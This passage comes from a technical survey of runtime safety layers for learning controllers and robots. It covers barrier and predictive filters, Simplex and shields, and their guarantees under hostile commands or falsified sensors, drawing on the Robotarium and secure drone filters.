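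Checking numerical rules at every step can be slow. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested five agents that had to steer around obstacles. Without a shield, the agents collided in 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of cases. With the shield there were no collisions, but running took 31 to 40 times as long, although the shield changed at most 11 per cent of the actions. The researchers therefore look for regions where they can prove that the agent's neural network is safe by itself, and use the shield only elsewhere. This saves time but loses an important advantage of shields, because engineers now need access to the network and have to repeat the proof whenever it changes.

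Shields can also use the agent's learned model of the environment. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extends this method to continuous states and actions, with probabilistic rather than absolute guarantees.

### Requirements that change during operation

A robot exploring a building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one changes the safety requirement. If each of 400 grid cells may contain an obstacle, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible requirements, too many to compute a shield for each. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* computes one shield per cell in advance and, at runtime, combines the ones it needs.

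The combined shield starts with the actions that all the individual shields allow. Some states may then have no action, for example if one obstacle leaves only a left turn and another only a right turn. The algorithm marks these states as losing and works backwards again until every remaining state has an action. The result is the most permissive shield for the combined requirement on that grid.

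In tests on 70 navigation problems, this was up to five times faster than computing a new shield at every step. It still took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, and the longer times are far too slow for the simulated robot, which chose a new input every 0.1 seconds.

The robot also has to switch safely from one shield to the next. Each shield treats everything beyond the robot's field of view as an obstacle, so it keeps the robot within an area known to be clear. The old shield stays in control until the robot's current state is in the new shield's winning region. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot then never collides and always has an allowed action, provided that the obstacles do not move. In some of their simulations, however, the robot got stuck.

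## Where the guarantees agree and where they differ

Every proof so far preserves at least one safe way to continue from one cycle to the next. Hsu and colleagues turned this idea into a general theorem about filters with three parts: a monitor that accepts or rejects an input, a backup controller that can take over, and an intervention rule that decides which input reaches the machine. If the monitor accepts the backup in the starting state, the machine never violates a constraint, whichever source issues the commands.

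### The general theorem

Let F(x, u, d) be the next state under input u and disturbance d, b(x) the backup input in state x, and φ(x, u) the input that the filter returns for command u. Let Ω contain the states from which the backup controller alone would avoid a violation forever, under every permitted disturbance. The monitor computes a number M(x, u) and accepts u if the number is non-negative. The theorem has two conditions:

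1. If M(x, u) ≥ 0, then x violates no constraint and F(x, u, d) is in Ω for every permitted d.
2. If M(x, b(x)) ≥ 0, then M(x, φ(x, u)) ≥ 0 for every command u.

The first condition works in one direction only. The monitor must never accept a dangerous input, but it may reject harmless ones.

The proof assumes that the monitor accepts the backup in the starting state. It then also accepts whatever the filter returns, by the second condition. The starting state therefore violates nothing and the next state is in Ω, where the backup still works, by the first condition. The same argument applies to every later state. The command appears only in the phrase "for every command u", so the proof does not depend on where the command comes from.

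However, repeating this argument requires the monitor to accept the backup again at the next state, and the two conditions guarantee only that the backup would work. For example, a monitor for the car might accept an input only if the present speed is at most 1 and full braking would still work after the next cycle. Far from the wall, a car at speed 0.95 may accelerate to 1.05. At that speed, the monitor rejects every input, including full braking, so the second condition no longer requires anything. A filter that passed all commands from then on would meet both conditions and let the car hit the wall.

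The gap closes if the monitor accepts the backup in every state that an accepted input may lead to, or if the filter applies the backup whenever the monitor rejects the command. Hsu and colleagues leave this step implicit, but their example filters meet the first condition.

The backup can be anything. *Human-AI Safety*, a 2024 paper that applies the framework to an AI system's outputs to a person, requires only that the monitor accurately predict whether the backup will succeed.

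Hsu and colleagues also state the theorem in terms of the information a machine has, which may not include its full state. In one of their examples, a robot in an unmapped building counts as failing if it leaves the known free area. The monitor accepts an action only if the robot could then brake to a stop inside that area. The known free area can only grow, so a braking plan that works now will still work later. Corsi and colleagues use the same reasoning in their shields for a robot exploring a building. In both cases, the reasoning holds only if the obstacles do not move.

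### Barrier filters and recovery plans as special cases

In a reachability filter, M(x, u) is the worst value V that the next state could have, and the backup is the input that makes this worst value as high as possible. For a barrier filter, Hsu and colleagues use

M(x, u) = min{ h(x), ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) }.

The implied backup is the input that raises h fastest, although the filter may never apply it. It only has to remain available.

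When the car is at x1 = −1 with speed 1, the barrier monitor with α(h) = h gives full acceleration a score of −3, half braking 0 and full braking 1, so it rejects the first and accepts the other two. With a cycle of 0.1, the reachability monitor gives full acceleration 0.29 and accepts it. Both monitors satisfy the first condition, which allows a monitor to be stricter than necessary.

A filter that simulates its backup needs only a yes-or-no monitor, and the test it already applies to the simulated run serves as that monitor. If a run passes the test, the rest of that run also passes one cycle later.

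A predictive filter accepts an input if some admissible plan begins with that input, without using a separate monitor. Its backup is the remainder of the last plan. Because this backup changes at every cycle, the theorem applies only if the stored plan is counted as part of the state.

### Testing a shield against the theorem

Hsu and colleagues do not derive a shield from the theorem, so the following check is an inference from their definitions. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) defines a post-shield as a function of the history and the chosen action. The post-shield returns the chosen action if that action is allowed, and otherwise returns the set of allowed actions. Adding a rule that picks one action from this set turns the post-shield into a filter.

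A post-shield from a safety game fits the theorem. Let the monitor return 1 for an action if the current state and every state the action could lead to are in the winning region, and −1 otherwise. On the grid without ice, at d = 3 and v = 2, accelerating scores −1, while holding and braking score 1. Let the backup be one fixed allowed action in each state. The theorem's first condition holds because the backup keeps the car in the winning region forever. The second holds because the post-shield returns only allowed actions. Every state in the region has an allowed action, so the monitor also accepts the backup at the next step. Requirements with memory, such as the valve rule, fit too if x includes the automaton's state.

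A pre-shield's guarantee covers every controller only if trusted software makes the final choice from the list of allowed actions. Cano and colleagues define a pre-shield's effect as the overlap between the actions the controller is willing to take and those the shield allows. If a controller is willing only to accelerate, the overlap at d = 3 and v = 2 is empty because the shield doesn't allow acceleration there. Both kinds of shield are computed in the same way, from the most permissive winning strategy.

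### The methods side by side

The theorem shows why all these layers can work with unverified controllers, but not how much each layer restricts the machine or how much work the layer takes to build. The table compares the standard versions.

| | Barrier filter | Reachability filter | Predictive filter | Simplex | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Limits on the state | Limits on the state, or reaching a target | Limits on the state | Limits on the state | Formula in temporal logic |
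| Model | Equations of motion, usually linear in the input | Equations of motion with about six variables at most | Equations of motion that an optimiser can handle | Equations to simulate, or a set proved safe in advance | Finite model of all possible outcomes, sometimes with probabilities |
| Commands | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous or discrete | Usually a list of actions |
| Replacement | Nearest input that meets the barrier condition | Safest input | First input of the admissible plan that starts nearest to the command | Backup input | An allowed action, chosen by the agent or by a fixed rule |
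| Guarantee | For an exact model; robust with a robust barrier function | Robust | For an exact model; robust or probabilistic with suitable margins | For an exact model; robust if the test covers the worst case | Robust on the finite model, or probabilistic |
| Work beforehand | Find a valid function | Compute the value function on a grid | Find a terminal set and any margins | Design a backup and a set it can hold | Build the model and solve the game |
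| Work at each cycle | Small quadratic program | Evaluate the next state | Optimise a whole plan | One test or simulation | Look up the state |
| What voids the guarantee | Weaker brakes than assumed; use of slack | Disturbance beyond the bound; new obstacle; approximate values | Missing terminal set; disturbance beyond the margins; new obstacle on the plan | Backup that behaves differently from its model; new obstacle on its path | Outcome missing from the model; wrong reading of the state |

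Some failures affect every guarantee. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical machines, says that besides a correct optimisation, a filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. It also warns that voltage problems can cause bit errors, and that a shared power supply can expose otherwise isolated components to the same fault. A filter may therefore fail together with the controller it corrects, even if it runs on separate software.

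*Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems* (Singletary, 2022) says that barrier functions need a very accurate model, which is one reason they are less common on real machines.

### Nearest input or permitted action

Barrier and predictive filters measure how far an input is from the command, but a safety game only classifies actions as allowed or forbidden. A designer who wants the replacement to stay close to the command has to add that preference, as Corsi and colleagues do.

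Simplex doesn't measure distance either, since it can apply only the command or the full backup. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) classifies Simplex and the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues as action replacement, and filters that look for a nearby safe action as action projection. This division is a better guide to the machine's behaviour than the names "filter" and "shield", since a car with a replacement layer would brake just as suddenly under either name.

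The paper also notes that most layers of both kinds intervene only when a command fails a test. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) makes the response more gradual. It orders filters by how much safety margin they preserve and scores, from 0 to 1, how much the policy should be trusted given the current information. Its base filter checks how much room is left for braking and, if that falls below a threshold, blends the command with a braking input in a fixed ratio.

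How often a layer intervenes also depends on what it tests. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs by the states in which each leaves the command unchanged. One, model predictive shielding, tests whether the backup would work after one more cycle of the normal controller. Another, gatekeeper, searches for the longest time that the machine could follow its normal controller before switching to the backup. The paper proves that model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper, and that gatekeeper leaves the command unchanged in at least as many states.

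Suppose a car approaches a pillar and its controller is about to steer around it. In one more cycle the car will be too close to stop in time, so model predictive shielding brakes now. Gatekeeper can determine that the car will pass the pillar and be able to stop on the open road beyond, so it lets the controller continue. To do this, it has to predict several seconds of the controller's behaviour, which is possible for a program it can simulate but much harder for a human driver. Without that prediction, gatekeeper loses this advantage over model predictive shielding.

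### Requirements over time and physical motion

A shield can enforce an order of events or a deadline directly because its automaton tracks what has happened. Barrier and predictive filters work directly with speed and acceleration, without dividing the road into cells. Researchers have also extended shields to continuous quantities like these, and filters to event orders and deadlines.

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) extends the value function used in safety filters to temporal logic formulas. The value measures how well the best possible future would satisfy the formula, given the history so far. The filter passes a command if the value stays non-negative and otherwise applies the action with the highest value. For systems without disturbances, the paper uses the theorem of Hsu and colleagues to prove that the value never becomes negative with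 this filter. An extension to games is future work.

A non-negative value means only that the machine can still satisfy the formula. The filter therefore has the same difficulty with "eventually" as a shield that only keeps the goal reachable, and a deadline solves it here too. So and colleagues prove that the filtered system satisfies the formula if every "until" in it has a time limit. ("Eventually" is a special case of "until".)

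In a grid-world test of the filter, two agents had to reach a worksite within 60 steps, collect their gear first, fetch a key before opening doors, keep exactly two cells apart, and repeatedly visit a wood pile and a saw. One agent followed a policy made for this task, while the other followed one made only for getting coffee or, in a second test, tea. With a filter for the full requirement, the pair completed the task in both tests. With a filter for the safety rules alone, they stayed safe but blocked each other. A small Crazyflie drone, with a controller made only to reach the worksite, met a reduced version of the requirement only under the full filter. These results go beyond what the proof covers, because the repeated visits had no deadline.

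Singletary also enforces temporal-logic requirements, using barrier functions for systems that move in discrete steps. Another design in the same dissertation divides the work between levels. A planner handles safety in discrete time, a predictive controller turns its plan into reference signals, and a lower level tracks those signals in continuous time with its own safety guarantee. This avoids putting both the mission rules and the detailed physics into one large game.

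Cano and colleagues present shields that limit speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which they calculate from recent positions on a grid. With time steps of length 1, the speed is s_t − s_{t−1} and the acceleration is s_t − 2s_{t−1} + s_{t−2}, where s_t is the position at step t. To limit acceleration, the shield has to remember the last two positions, and each further derivative requires one more. Cano and colleagues prove that, in general, less memory is not enough.

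Storing past positions makes the game grow quickly. On a grid of about 40 by 40 positions with limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the standard method took 39.7 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes. A second version, which stores one position fewer, took 1.9 seconds and 0.2 gigabytes. A third version adds the limits one at a time, starting with speed and then acceleration, and discards losing states at each stage. On a grid of about 470 by 120 with four limits, the third version took 19 seconds and the second took 48, while the standard method did not finish within a minute. None of the three finished the hardest case within a minute. The shield is the most permissive one for the grid, but Cano and colleagues leave its effect on the continuous motion for future study.

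### Robust and probabilistic guarantees

Filters and shields both come with robust and probabilistic guarantees. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the word "absolute" for the robust kind, which on a finite model covers every outcome that the model includes. Hsu and colleagues write the probabilistic kind as

P(no violation at any time) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probabilistic guarantee becomes the robust guarantee when δ = 0, provided the distribution can produce every disturbance within the bound. Their theorem is for robust filters, though they note that it has probabilistic counterparts.

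The type of guarantee depends largely on what engineers know about the disturbance. If they have a bound, they can often add it to an existing method. A robust barrier filter's condition must hold for every disturbance in the set. Hobbs and colleagues show that if the disturbance enters linearly and its set has finitely many corners, the filter needs to check only the corners. For the car on a slope that adds or removes up to 0.2 of acceleration, the filter makes two checks. The robust function is h = −1.6·x1 − x2². With α(h) = h, accounting for the slope lowers the highest permitted input at x1 = −1 and speed 1 from −0.5 to −0.7.

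If engineers learn the model from data, the statistical method affects what they can prove. Schoellig and colleagues compare the main options. Linear regression can supply a bounded set of possible model coefficients, which supports a robust guarantee. A Gaussian process, which gives each prediction an error estimate, usually supports a probabilistic guarantee. Engineers can also use the Gaussian process to define a likely region and protect against everything in it. This protection is robust inside the region, but the region contains the true model only with a certain probability. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shields for uncertain probabilities have the same two-part guarantee. In both cases, a wrong statistical assumption can make the stated confidence too high.

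Two probabilistic guarantees with the same percentage can also cover different periods. Hsu and colleagues note that some methods limit the risk at each step or over a fixed horizon instead of over the whole run, and small risks then add up, as they did for the delivery robot. A comparison of methods therefore has to state the period each probability covers.

Robust guarantees avoid this accumulation but can make a machine too cautious around people. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype cars that took the motorway exit after failing to merge into moderately busy traffic. Some filters use observations of other drivers to narrow the range of behaviour they guard against. This makes the car less cautious, but the guarantee usually no longer holds for all time unless designers add assumptions about how people drive.

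### What researchers call a shield

Authors use the names for these layers inconsistently. Hobbs and colleagues write "shielding (i.e. RTA)", where RTA means runtime assurance, and explain that researchers in safe reinforcement learning often call such a layer a shield. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* counts the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues as safety filters.

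The same work can fall into different categories in different surveys. Fisac and colleagues published a reachability-based safety framework for robots in 2019. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists it, along with Simplex designs, as shielding for continuous systems, while Cano and colleagues mention it in their discussion of safety filters. Hsu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both class model predictive shielding as a safety filter, despite its name. It predicts a recovery, as a predictive filter does, but uses a fixed backup instead of an optimised plan. It doesn't solve a game or need a formula in logic.

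The name also gives little information about the guarantee. Hsu and colleagues describe a statistical version of model predictive shielding that samples disturbances and offers only a probabilistic guarantee. They also include filters that use learned neural monitors and have no guarantee.

A workable way to distinguish shields from safety filters is by how they determine what is safe. A shield solves a game or calculates risks on a finite model with a formal specification, while a safety filter in the narrow sense derives the permitted inputs from equations of motion, through a safe set, a barrier function or a recovery plan. Runtime assurance covers both. By this definition, model predictive shielding is a filter and the grid-based layers of Cano and colleagues are shields. The grid-world layer of So and colleagues is also a shield, although they call it a filter. Reachability methods are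 harder to classify because their solvers also work on a grid but use it to approximate continuous motion.

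## Commands from a source that cannot be trusted

The general theorem holds for every command, so it applies equally to a broken joystick, a student's faulty program and a person who wants to wreck the machine. Hobbs and colleagues caution that they intend runtime assurance to increase confidence in a machine's safety, and that there should already be some confidence in the main controller.

How much the guarantee protects against a hostile source depends on what else the source can influence and what harm it seeks. The source may control only the command, or it may choose from a list that a shield supplies. It may also be able to alter the sensor readings or the filter's own software. It may seek a harm that the constraints don't cover.

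### When the source controls only the command

The guarantee holds in full even when the source of commands cannot be trusted, but it covers only the absence of forbidden events. If the source never commands acceleration, a stationary car stays where it is and the filter changes nothing. A source that always commands full acceleration keeps the car at the wall, where an unlatched switching filter makes the car chatter.

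A hostile source can also keep the machine near the edge of the safe set, where small modelling errors matter most. Suppose the car's brakes deliver a deceleration of 0.95 instead of the 1 that the filter assumes. A driver who always leaves half a unit to spare may never notice, even after months of driving. But if a source pushes the least restrictive filter to its limit, so that the car is at x1 = −2 with speed 2, the car needs about 2.1 units to stop and has only 2, so it hits the wall at a speed of about 0.45.

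Designers can add a buffer for such errors. They can also latch the filter, so that a source that keeps sending unsafe commands loses control until an operator has investigated, but this also ends the task. For the machine to do useful work regardless of the source, the requirement must include progress, as it did for the earlier shield with a deadline.

### The Robotarium

The Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, lets people anywhere submit control programs for a swarm of small robots. It runs each program on the real machines and returns the data and a video. *The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) describes a design that should prevent damage even with "untrustworthy or malicious users".

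In his 2020 talk *Robotarium*, project leader Magnus Egerstedt explains that the laboratory could not simply restrict users' programs, because researchers need to try ideas the designers never imagined, including bad ones. A teaching laboratory, by contrast, can let students adjust three numbers in a standard controller and forbid everything else. After the laboratory opened in August 2017, users' code broke many robots, and some of the flying ones fell out of the air (Egerstedt, 2020).

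Existing collision-avoidance methods did not suit the laboratory. Many push robots apart with a force that grows steeply at short range, which stops a dense swarm from packing together. Others use the robot's goal, which the laboratory doesn't know when it runs a submitted program. The team therefore treated each program as a black box and put a barrier filter between it and the robots.

For each pair of robots, h is the square of the distance between them minus the square of the smallest permitted distance. Suppose two robots are 20 centimetres apart, the smallest permitted distance is 8 centimetres, and both are commanded to drive at each other at 10 centimetres per second. Then h = 20² − 8² = 336, and it falls at twice the distance times the closing speed. With α(h) = h, the closing speed can be at most 336/40 = 8.4 centimetres per second, so the filter slows each robot to 4.2. The limit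 on closing speed drops to 1.8 centimetres per second when the robots are 10 centimetres apart, and to zero at 8 centimetres.

The filter corrects all the robots together. If the second robot's command is to stand still, the nearest safe pair of inputs has the first robot driving at 9.2 centimetres per second and the second backing away at 0.8. Egerstedt also shows a large robot that does not give way while the small ones move aside. The swarm stays safe in that case, but the correction is no longer minimally invasive.

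Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* that stopping every robot always satisfies the filter's conditions, because the filter models each robot's velocity as equal to its input. The filter's program therefore always has a solution in the model, whereas the program for a car may have none if the brakes are weaker than the designer assumed. However, the number of robot pairs grows from 45 for ten robots to 4,950 for a hundred. For a hundred robots, one central computation took 78 milliseconds, too slow for 30 updates per second. If each robot considers only its neighbours, the time falls to 5.4 milliseconds per robot.

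The filter was one of several protections. In the 2016 design, staff screened applicants by hand, users could not steer the robots live, and every program first ran in simulation. The simulator repeated each experiment 50 times with random errors and scored it on the energy the robots lost in collisions. A program that scored well enough could run without the filter. By 2020, Egerstedt says, users could also email to argue for running without it.

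This exemption suits careless users better than hostile ones, because a simulation only samples a program's behaviour and the program could behave differently once it controls real robots. The filter's proof covers whatever the program does next, so it avoids this weakness. Small risks of collision also add up in a laboratory that runs around the clock, which the second 2016 paper gives as another reason to prefer a proof.

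### Collisions and the service record

Many users had no collision avoidance in their own code, so the filter was often all that kept the robots apart. Robots still collided with the filter on. In *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed*, Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt (2019) trace the collisions to wheel slip and lost radio messages, which the model did not include. The proof no longer applied because the robots had stopped behaving like the model, not because of the users' commands. An operator had to flag the affected experiments so that they could be run again.

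The remedy was a robust barrier filter, which assumes that each wheel's speed can differ from its input by up to 5 radians per second, a fifth of the maximum, and protects against the worst combination of these errors. At the smallest permitted distance, the robots now have to back away instead of standing still, because a slip could bring them closer together.

Emam and colleagues tested both filters on 22 robots arranged in a circle. Each robot had to drive to the opposite side, which sent all of them through the centre, and they did this repeatedly over a long period. Robots were closer together than permitted for a total of 138 seconds with the ordinary filter, and never with the robust one. The robust filter increased the average computing time only from 4.0 to 4.5 milliseconds. The experiment tested only this task, though it is a hard one for a collision filter.

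The Robotarium later ran for a year without constant supervision. Wilson, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021) report in *The Robotarium* that 0.76 per cent of the 3,402 experiments submitted that year, or about 26, failed and needed a person to recover the system. This figure counts interventions rather than collisions, so it measures the reliability of the whole laboratory, which by then also had new robots and software.

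Egerstedt estimates that the Robotarium had about 1,200 registered users by 2020, although 40 per cent of them never ran an experiment. Researchers outside his group had published more than 100 peer-reviewed papers with results from the laboratory. *PUPPET* (2026) still cites it as a representative remote robotics laboratory. Other remote laboratories have relied on human supervision instead. The robot arena in *UMBRELLA* (2024) holds up to 20 robots, requires every program to pass a simulation and runs experiments only when a technician is present.

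Many of the Robotarium's experiments were class projects, and its users included biologists and social scientists as well as control theorists. Its record is therefore good evidence that a filter can handle thousands of programs written by people who never thought about collisions, but much weaker evidence that it can handle users who try to cause them.

### When the source chooses from a list

A pre-shield leaves the final choice to the agent, so a hostile agent may choose a forbidden action. In the "masked" learning algorithms that *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions, the forbidden actions are an extra input to the agent's own program. A faulty or hostile program can ignore that input, and then nothing stops a forbidden action from reaching the machine.

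Trusted software outside the agent therefore has to make the final choice. This takes little computation, because the software only checks whether the agent's action is on the list of allowed actions and replaces it if it is not. The setup works as a pre-shield if the agent keeps to the list and as a post-shield if it does not.

Even with this check, a hostile source can exploit a probabilistic shield by taking the riskiest permitted action every time, as the delivery robot did with its shortcut. An ordinary agent might take the shortcut only when it is late, so a trial with that agent would make the shield look much safer than it is. An assessment of the shield against a hostile source needs to measure the risk of the worst sequence of actions that the shield permits.

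Shields that limit the total risk close this gap. In the version with a risk budget, the trusted software must check the agent's proposed budgets as well as its action. In the version that Heck and colleagues build from logs, a hostile source could make the shield useless by filling the logs with useless choices, but the total risk would stay within the limit.

All these calculations also assume that the source of the commands can't influence the events that the shield treats as random. Suppose a drone's shield assumes a small probability that another aircraft will swerve into the drone's path. If whoever commands the drone also controls the other aircraft, that probability is no longer reliable. A shield that solves a game treats the environment as an opponent, so its guarantee holds even if the two aircraft cooperate, provided that its model includes everything the other aircraft can do.

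### When the source can alter the sensor readings

A filter's proof assumes that the filter has the machine's true state, or known bounds on it. If the car is at x1 = −1 with speed 1, the barrier filter with α(h) = h permits an input of at most −0.5, but if a false reading puts the car at x1 = −2, it permits up to +0.5. A sensor that always overstates the distance by one unit would let the filter bring the car to rest one unit beyond the wall, even though the filter's arithmetic was correct.

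Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, design a filter for drones that trusts no single sensor. It assumes only that at most a given number of readings are false at once, and it does not need to know which. At each cycle it does the following:

1. It forms every group of readings that leaves out the permitted number of false ones.
2. For each group, it looks for a recent path that agrees with all the readings in the group, the inputs applied and the equations of motion.
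3. If such a path exists, its end is a plausible present state.
4. It finds the input closest to the command that satisfies the barrier condition in every plausible state.

At least one group contains only correct readings, so the true state is always among the plausible ones.

Suppose the car has two distance sensors, one of which may be false. They place the car at x1 = −2 and x1 = −1, and its speed is known to be 1. The highest safe input is +0.5 at the first position and −0.5 at the second, so the filter allows at most −0.5, which is safe whichever sensor is right. Extra sensors reduce unnecessary braking. If a third sensor also reports −2 and at most one of the three is false, the two that agree must be correct, and the limit returns to +0.5.

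Correct sensors also have small errors, so two of them rarely agree exactly. Tan and colleagues allow for errors up to a known bound, which turns each plausible state into a small region. If the distance readings can be off by 0.1, the limit in the two-sensor example drops from −0.5 to −0.6. A false reading within that bound is harmless because the margin for noise already covers it.

Tan and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe if the filter's program always has a solution, but that condition is hard to verify. Suppose one sensor has consistently placed the car at x1 = −0.4. At speed 1 the car needs 0.5 units to stop, so no input satisfies the barrier condition in that plausible state. They acknowledge that under some attacks the system risks a violation whatever it does. In their tests, the drone received a zero-velocity command whenever the program had no solution.

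### The drone tests

The drone flew a repeating path inside a square, at a constant height. The filter received two copies of the position and velocity readings in each direction, eight readings in total, and could tolerate one false reading. The tests covered four kinds of interference: a reading stuck at one value, added noise, a scaled reading and a shifted one. Each flight began with an ordinary barrier filter, then the interference started, and then the secure filter took over.

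With the ordinary filter, the real drone left the square under three of the four kinds of interference, all except noise. With the secure filter, the drone returned to the square and resumed its path, though it kept farther from one side when the reading was shifted. In simulation, with a smaller shift, the ordinary filter failed in only two of the four cases.

These results show that the method can run on a real drone with a simplified model, in which the drone follows velocity commands after a short lag and the autopilot handles the rest. They are a limited test of real attacks. The researchers introduced the false readings in software and did not tamper with the physical sensors. The second set of readings in the hardware test was a copy of the first, so the correct readings agreed more closely than readings from two independent sensors would. The secure filter also started only after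 the interference had begun, so the flights are better evidence of recovery than of uninterrupted safety.

### Integrity monitoring

Another defence is to monitor the readings and raise an alarm when they look wrong. The simplest monitors track statistics for each sensor separately. Tan and colleagues point out that this fails against more intelligent attacks, such as replaying old readings, because the replayed signal looks normal. A stronger check compares the sensors' readings with one another and with the equations of motion, since the sensors all measure the same physical process. For example, if a car brakes for a second and one sensor shows no loss of speed, something is wrong with that sensor or with the brakes.

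An alarm doesn't reveal the machine's true state, so the machine still needs a safe response. Some designs have a secondary controller that relies on a few protected sensors, which are assumed to be out of an attacker's reach. Others divide the sensors into groups and check for a faulty group. Both approaches can fail if an attacker can alter any sensor. Tan and colleagues also cite work on attacks that deactivate an existing safety filter without being detected, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that the filter is working.

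The secure filter makes the same comparison between readings and motion but does not wait for an alarm. It guards against every state the machine could be in, so it is more cautious than necessary when two positions remain possible. A monitor interferes less when there is no attack, but it protects the machine only if it detects an attack in time.

### When the source can reach the filter

A source that shares a computer with the filter may be able to delay it. This matters most for predictive filters, which need the most computing time, though a filter that has stored a recovery plan can follow it while it waits. If a filter relearns its model during operation, the source's commands also influence the data it learns from. If the source can rewrite the filter or switch it off, the filter's safety proof no longer applies.

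The Robotarium faces this problem because submitted programs run on the laboratory's own server, which also computes the filter. Egerstedt reports multiple cyberattacks on the laboratory and distinguishes them from the physical safety that barrier functions provide. The project divided the work in the same way, and *Safe and Secure Open-Access Multi-Robot Systems*, by Egerstedt, Ames and colleagues, lists one lead investigator for collision avoidance and another for cybersecurity. Wilson and colleagues include virtualisation, which can isolate a submitted program from the rest of a server, among the changes that made the laboratory more reliable. Such isolation maintains the proof's assumption that the source can only send commands.

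### Harms that the constraints do not name

Hobbs and colleagues give an everyday definition of safety that includes injury, pollution and even failure of the mission, but their mathematical definition covers only inequalities in the state. In one of their examples, two aircraft flying at the same altitude must stay at least 30 metres apart, and the state contains their positions and velocities. A filter built on this state cannot protect a third aircraft, because the state does not include one.

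In one of the first experiments that outside users ran on the Robotarium, five robots had to meet at a point while a sixth, programmed to be malicious, tried to prevent it. The barrier filter blocked only commands that would cause collisions, so it did not stop the sixth robot from interfering. The five met anyway because their own algorithm, from the University of Illinois, could tolerate faulty robots.

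A hostile source might even use the filter's correction to cause harm. If the source commands full acceleration towards a wall, the filter eventually brakes hard, and a car following close behind may not stop in time. The designer can add the car behind to the state and a safe gap to the constraints, but then the filter needs a sensor for that gap, and the safe set becomes smaller. Hsu and colleagues recommend stating the conditions under which a machine must work safely, such as the terrain, the weather and the behaviour of others nearby. Users can learn from this statement which harms the designer considered, but a hostile source can look for others.

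### Filters, Simplex and shields compared

The layers offer similar protection when the source controls only the command. They differ more in how they handle false sensor readings or a source that keeps sending unsafe commands.

| What the source can do | Barrier or predictive filter | Simplex | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send any command | Stays safe; keeps correcting a source that pushes | Stays safe; a latch can remove the source from control | Stays safe; a deadline can force progress |
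| Ignore a list of safe actions | Not applicable, since the filter sets the input | Not applicable, since the switch sets the input | A pre-shield needs a separate check; a post-shield does not |
| Falsify sensor readings | Must satisfy its conditions in every plausible state | Needs a backup that works from every plausible state | Must allow only actions that are safe in every plausible state |
| Cause a harm outside the constraints | No protection | No protection | No protection, though a formula can also forbid sequences of events |

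How well Simplex handles false sensor readings depends largely on whether its backup uses the sensors. Full braking needs no position reading, so a false one can delay braking but cannot misdirect it. An aircraft's loiter circle depends on navigation, so a false position could move the circle into a hillside.

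## Experiments on training under a filter or shield

A learning agent changes its commands in response to the filter. When the filter turns acceleration into braking, the agent observes the result of braking and learns from it. The safety proofs cover every command, so they hold whatever the agent learns. But what it learns from these corrections affects its learning speed, its final performance and how much it relies on the filter afterwards.

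*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists faster learning among the benefits of a shield, especially when rewards are rare. In its running example, a drone delivers a package between buildings in a wind. A drone that keeps crashing near the start seldom reaches the delivery point, so it seldom gets a reward, whereas a shielded drone spends all its training time in safe states. According to the same article, a shield can also slow learning, because overwriting actions limits what the agent tries and can break the link between an action and its reward.

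### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides the methods by how they correct the agent. Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses, as a pre-shield does. Replacement lets the agent choose, then swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be a random safe action or the output of a backup controller. Projection swaps an unsafe action for the nearest safe one, as a barrier filter does. Replacement was the most common of the three in the 47 papers surveyed.

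Each method changes the agent's behaviour in a different way. Take the grid car at d = 3 with v = 2 and no ice, where the shield forbids accelerating. Suppose the half-trained agent would accelerate with probability 0.6, hold its speed with probability 0.3 and brake with probability 0.1. The car then behaves as follows:

| Correction | Hold | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0.60 | 0.40 |
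| Replacement by the backup (braking) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Projection (holding is nearest to accelerating) | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Masking divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.4, so holding stays three times as likely as braking. The other methods change that ratio. Random replacement makes the agent explore more evenly, while projection moves all the forbidden probability onto one action. With continuous inputs, that action lies on the edge of the permitted range, so the agent tries the edge far more often than inputs further inside.

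Masking is simple when the agent chooses from a list of actions. In Q-learning, where the agent estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, the algorithm leaves out the forbidden actions when it looks for the best one. Masking is harder with continuous inputs. Krasowski and colleagues proposed what they describe as the first method for them, which maps the agent's whole range of commands into the permitted range. Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre, which can exclude inputs that the filter would permit. In the car example, at x1 = −2 with speed 1, the barrier filter with α(h) = h permits inputs from −1 to 0.5. The largest permitted range centred on zero runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the agent loses the ability to brake hard. At x1 = −1, the filter permits only −1 to −0.5, so no range centred on zero fits.

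### Which action gets the reward

Suppose the shield replaces "accelerate" with "hold" and the agent then receives a reward of 1. The learning algorithm could store any of these records:

- "accelerate" with a reward of 1;
- "accelerate" with a reward of 1 minus a penalty for the correction;
- "hold" with a reward of 1;
- two records, the penalised "accelerate" and the unpenalised "hold".

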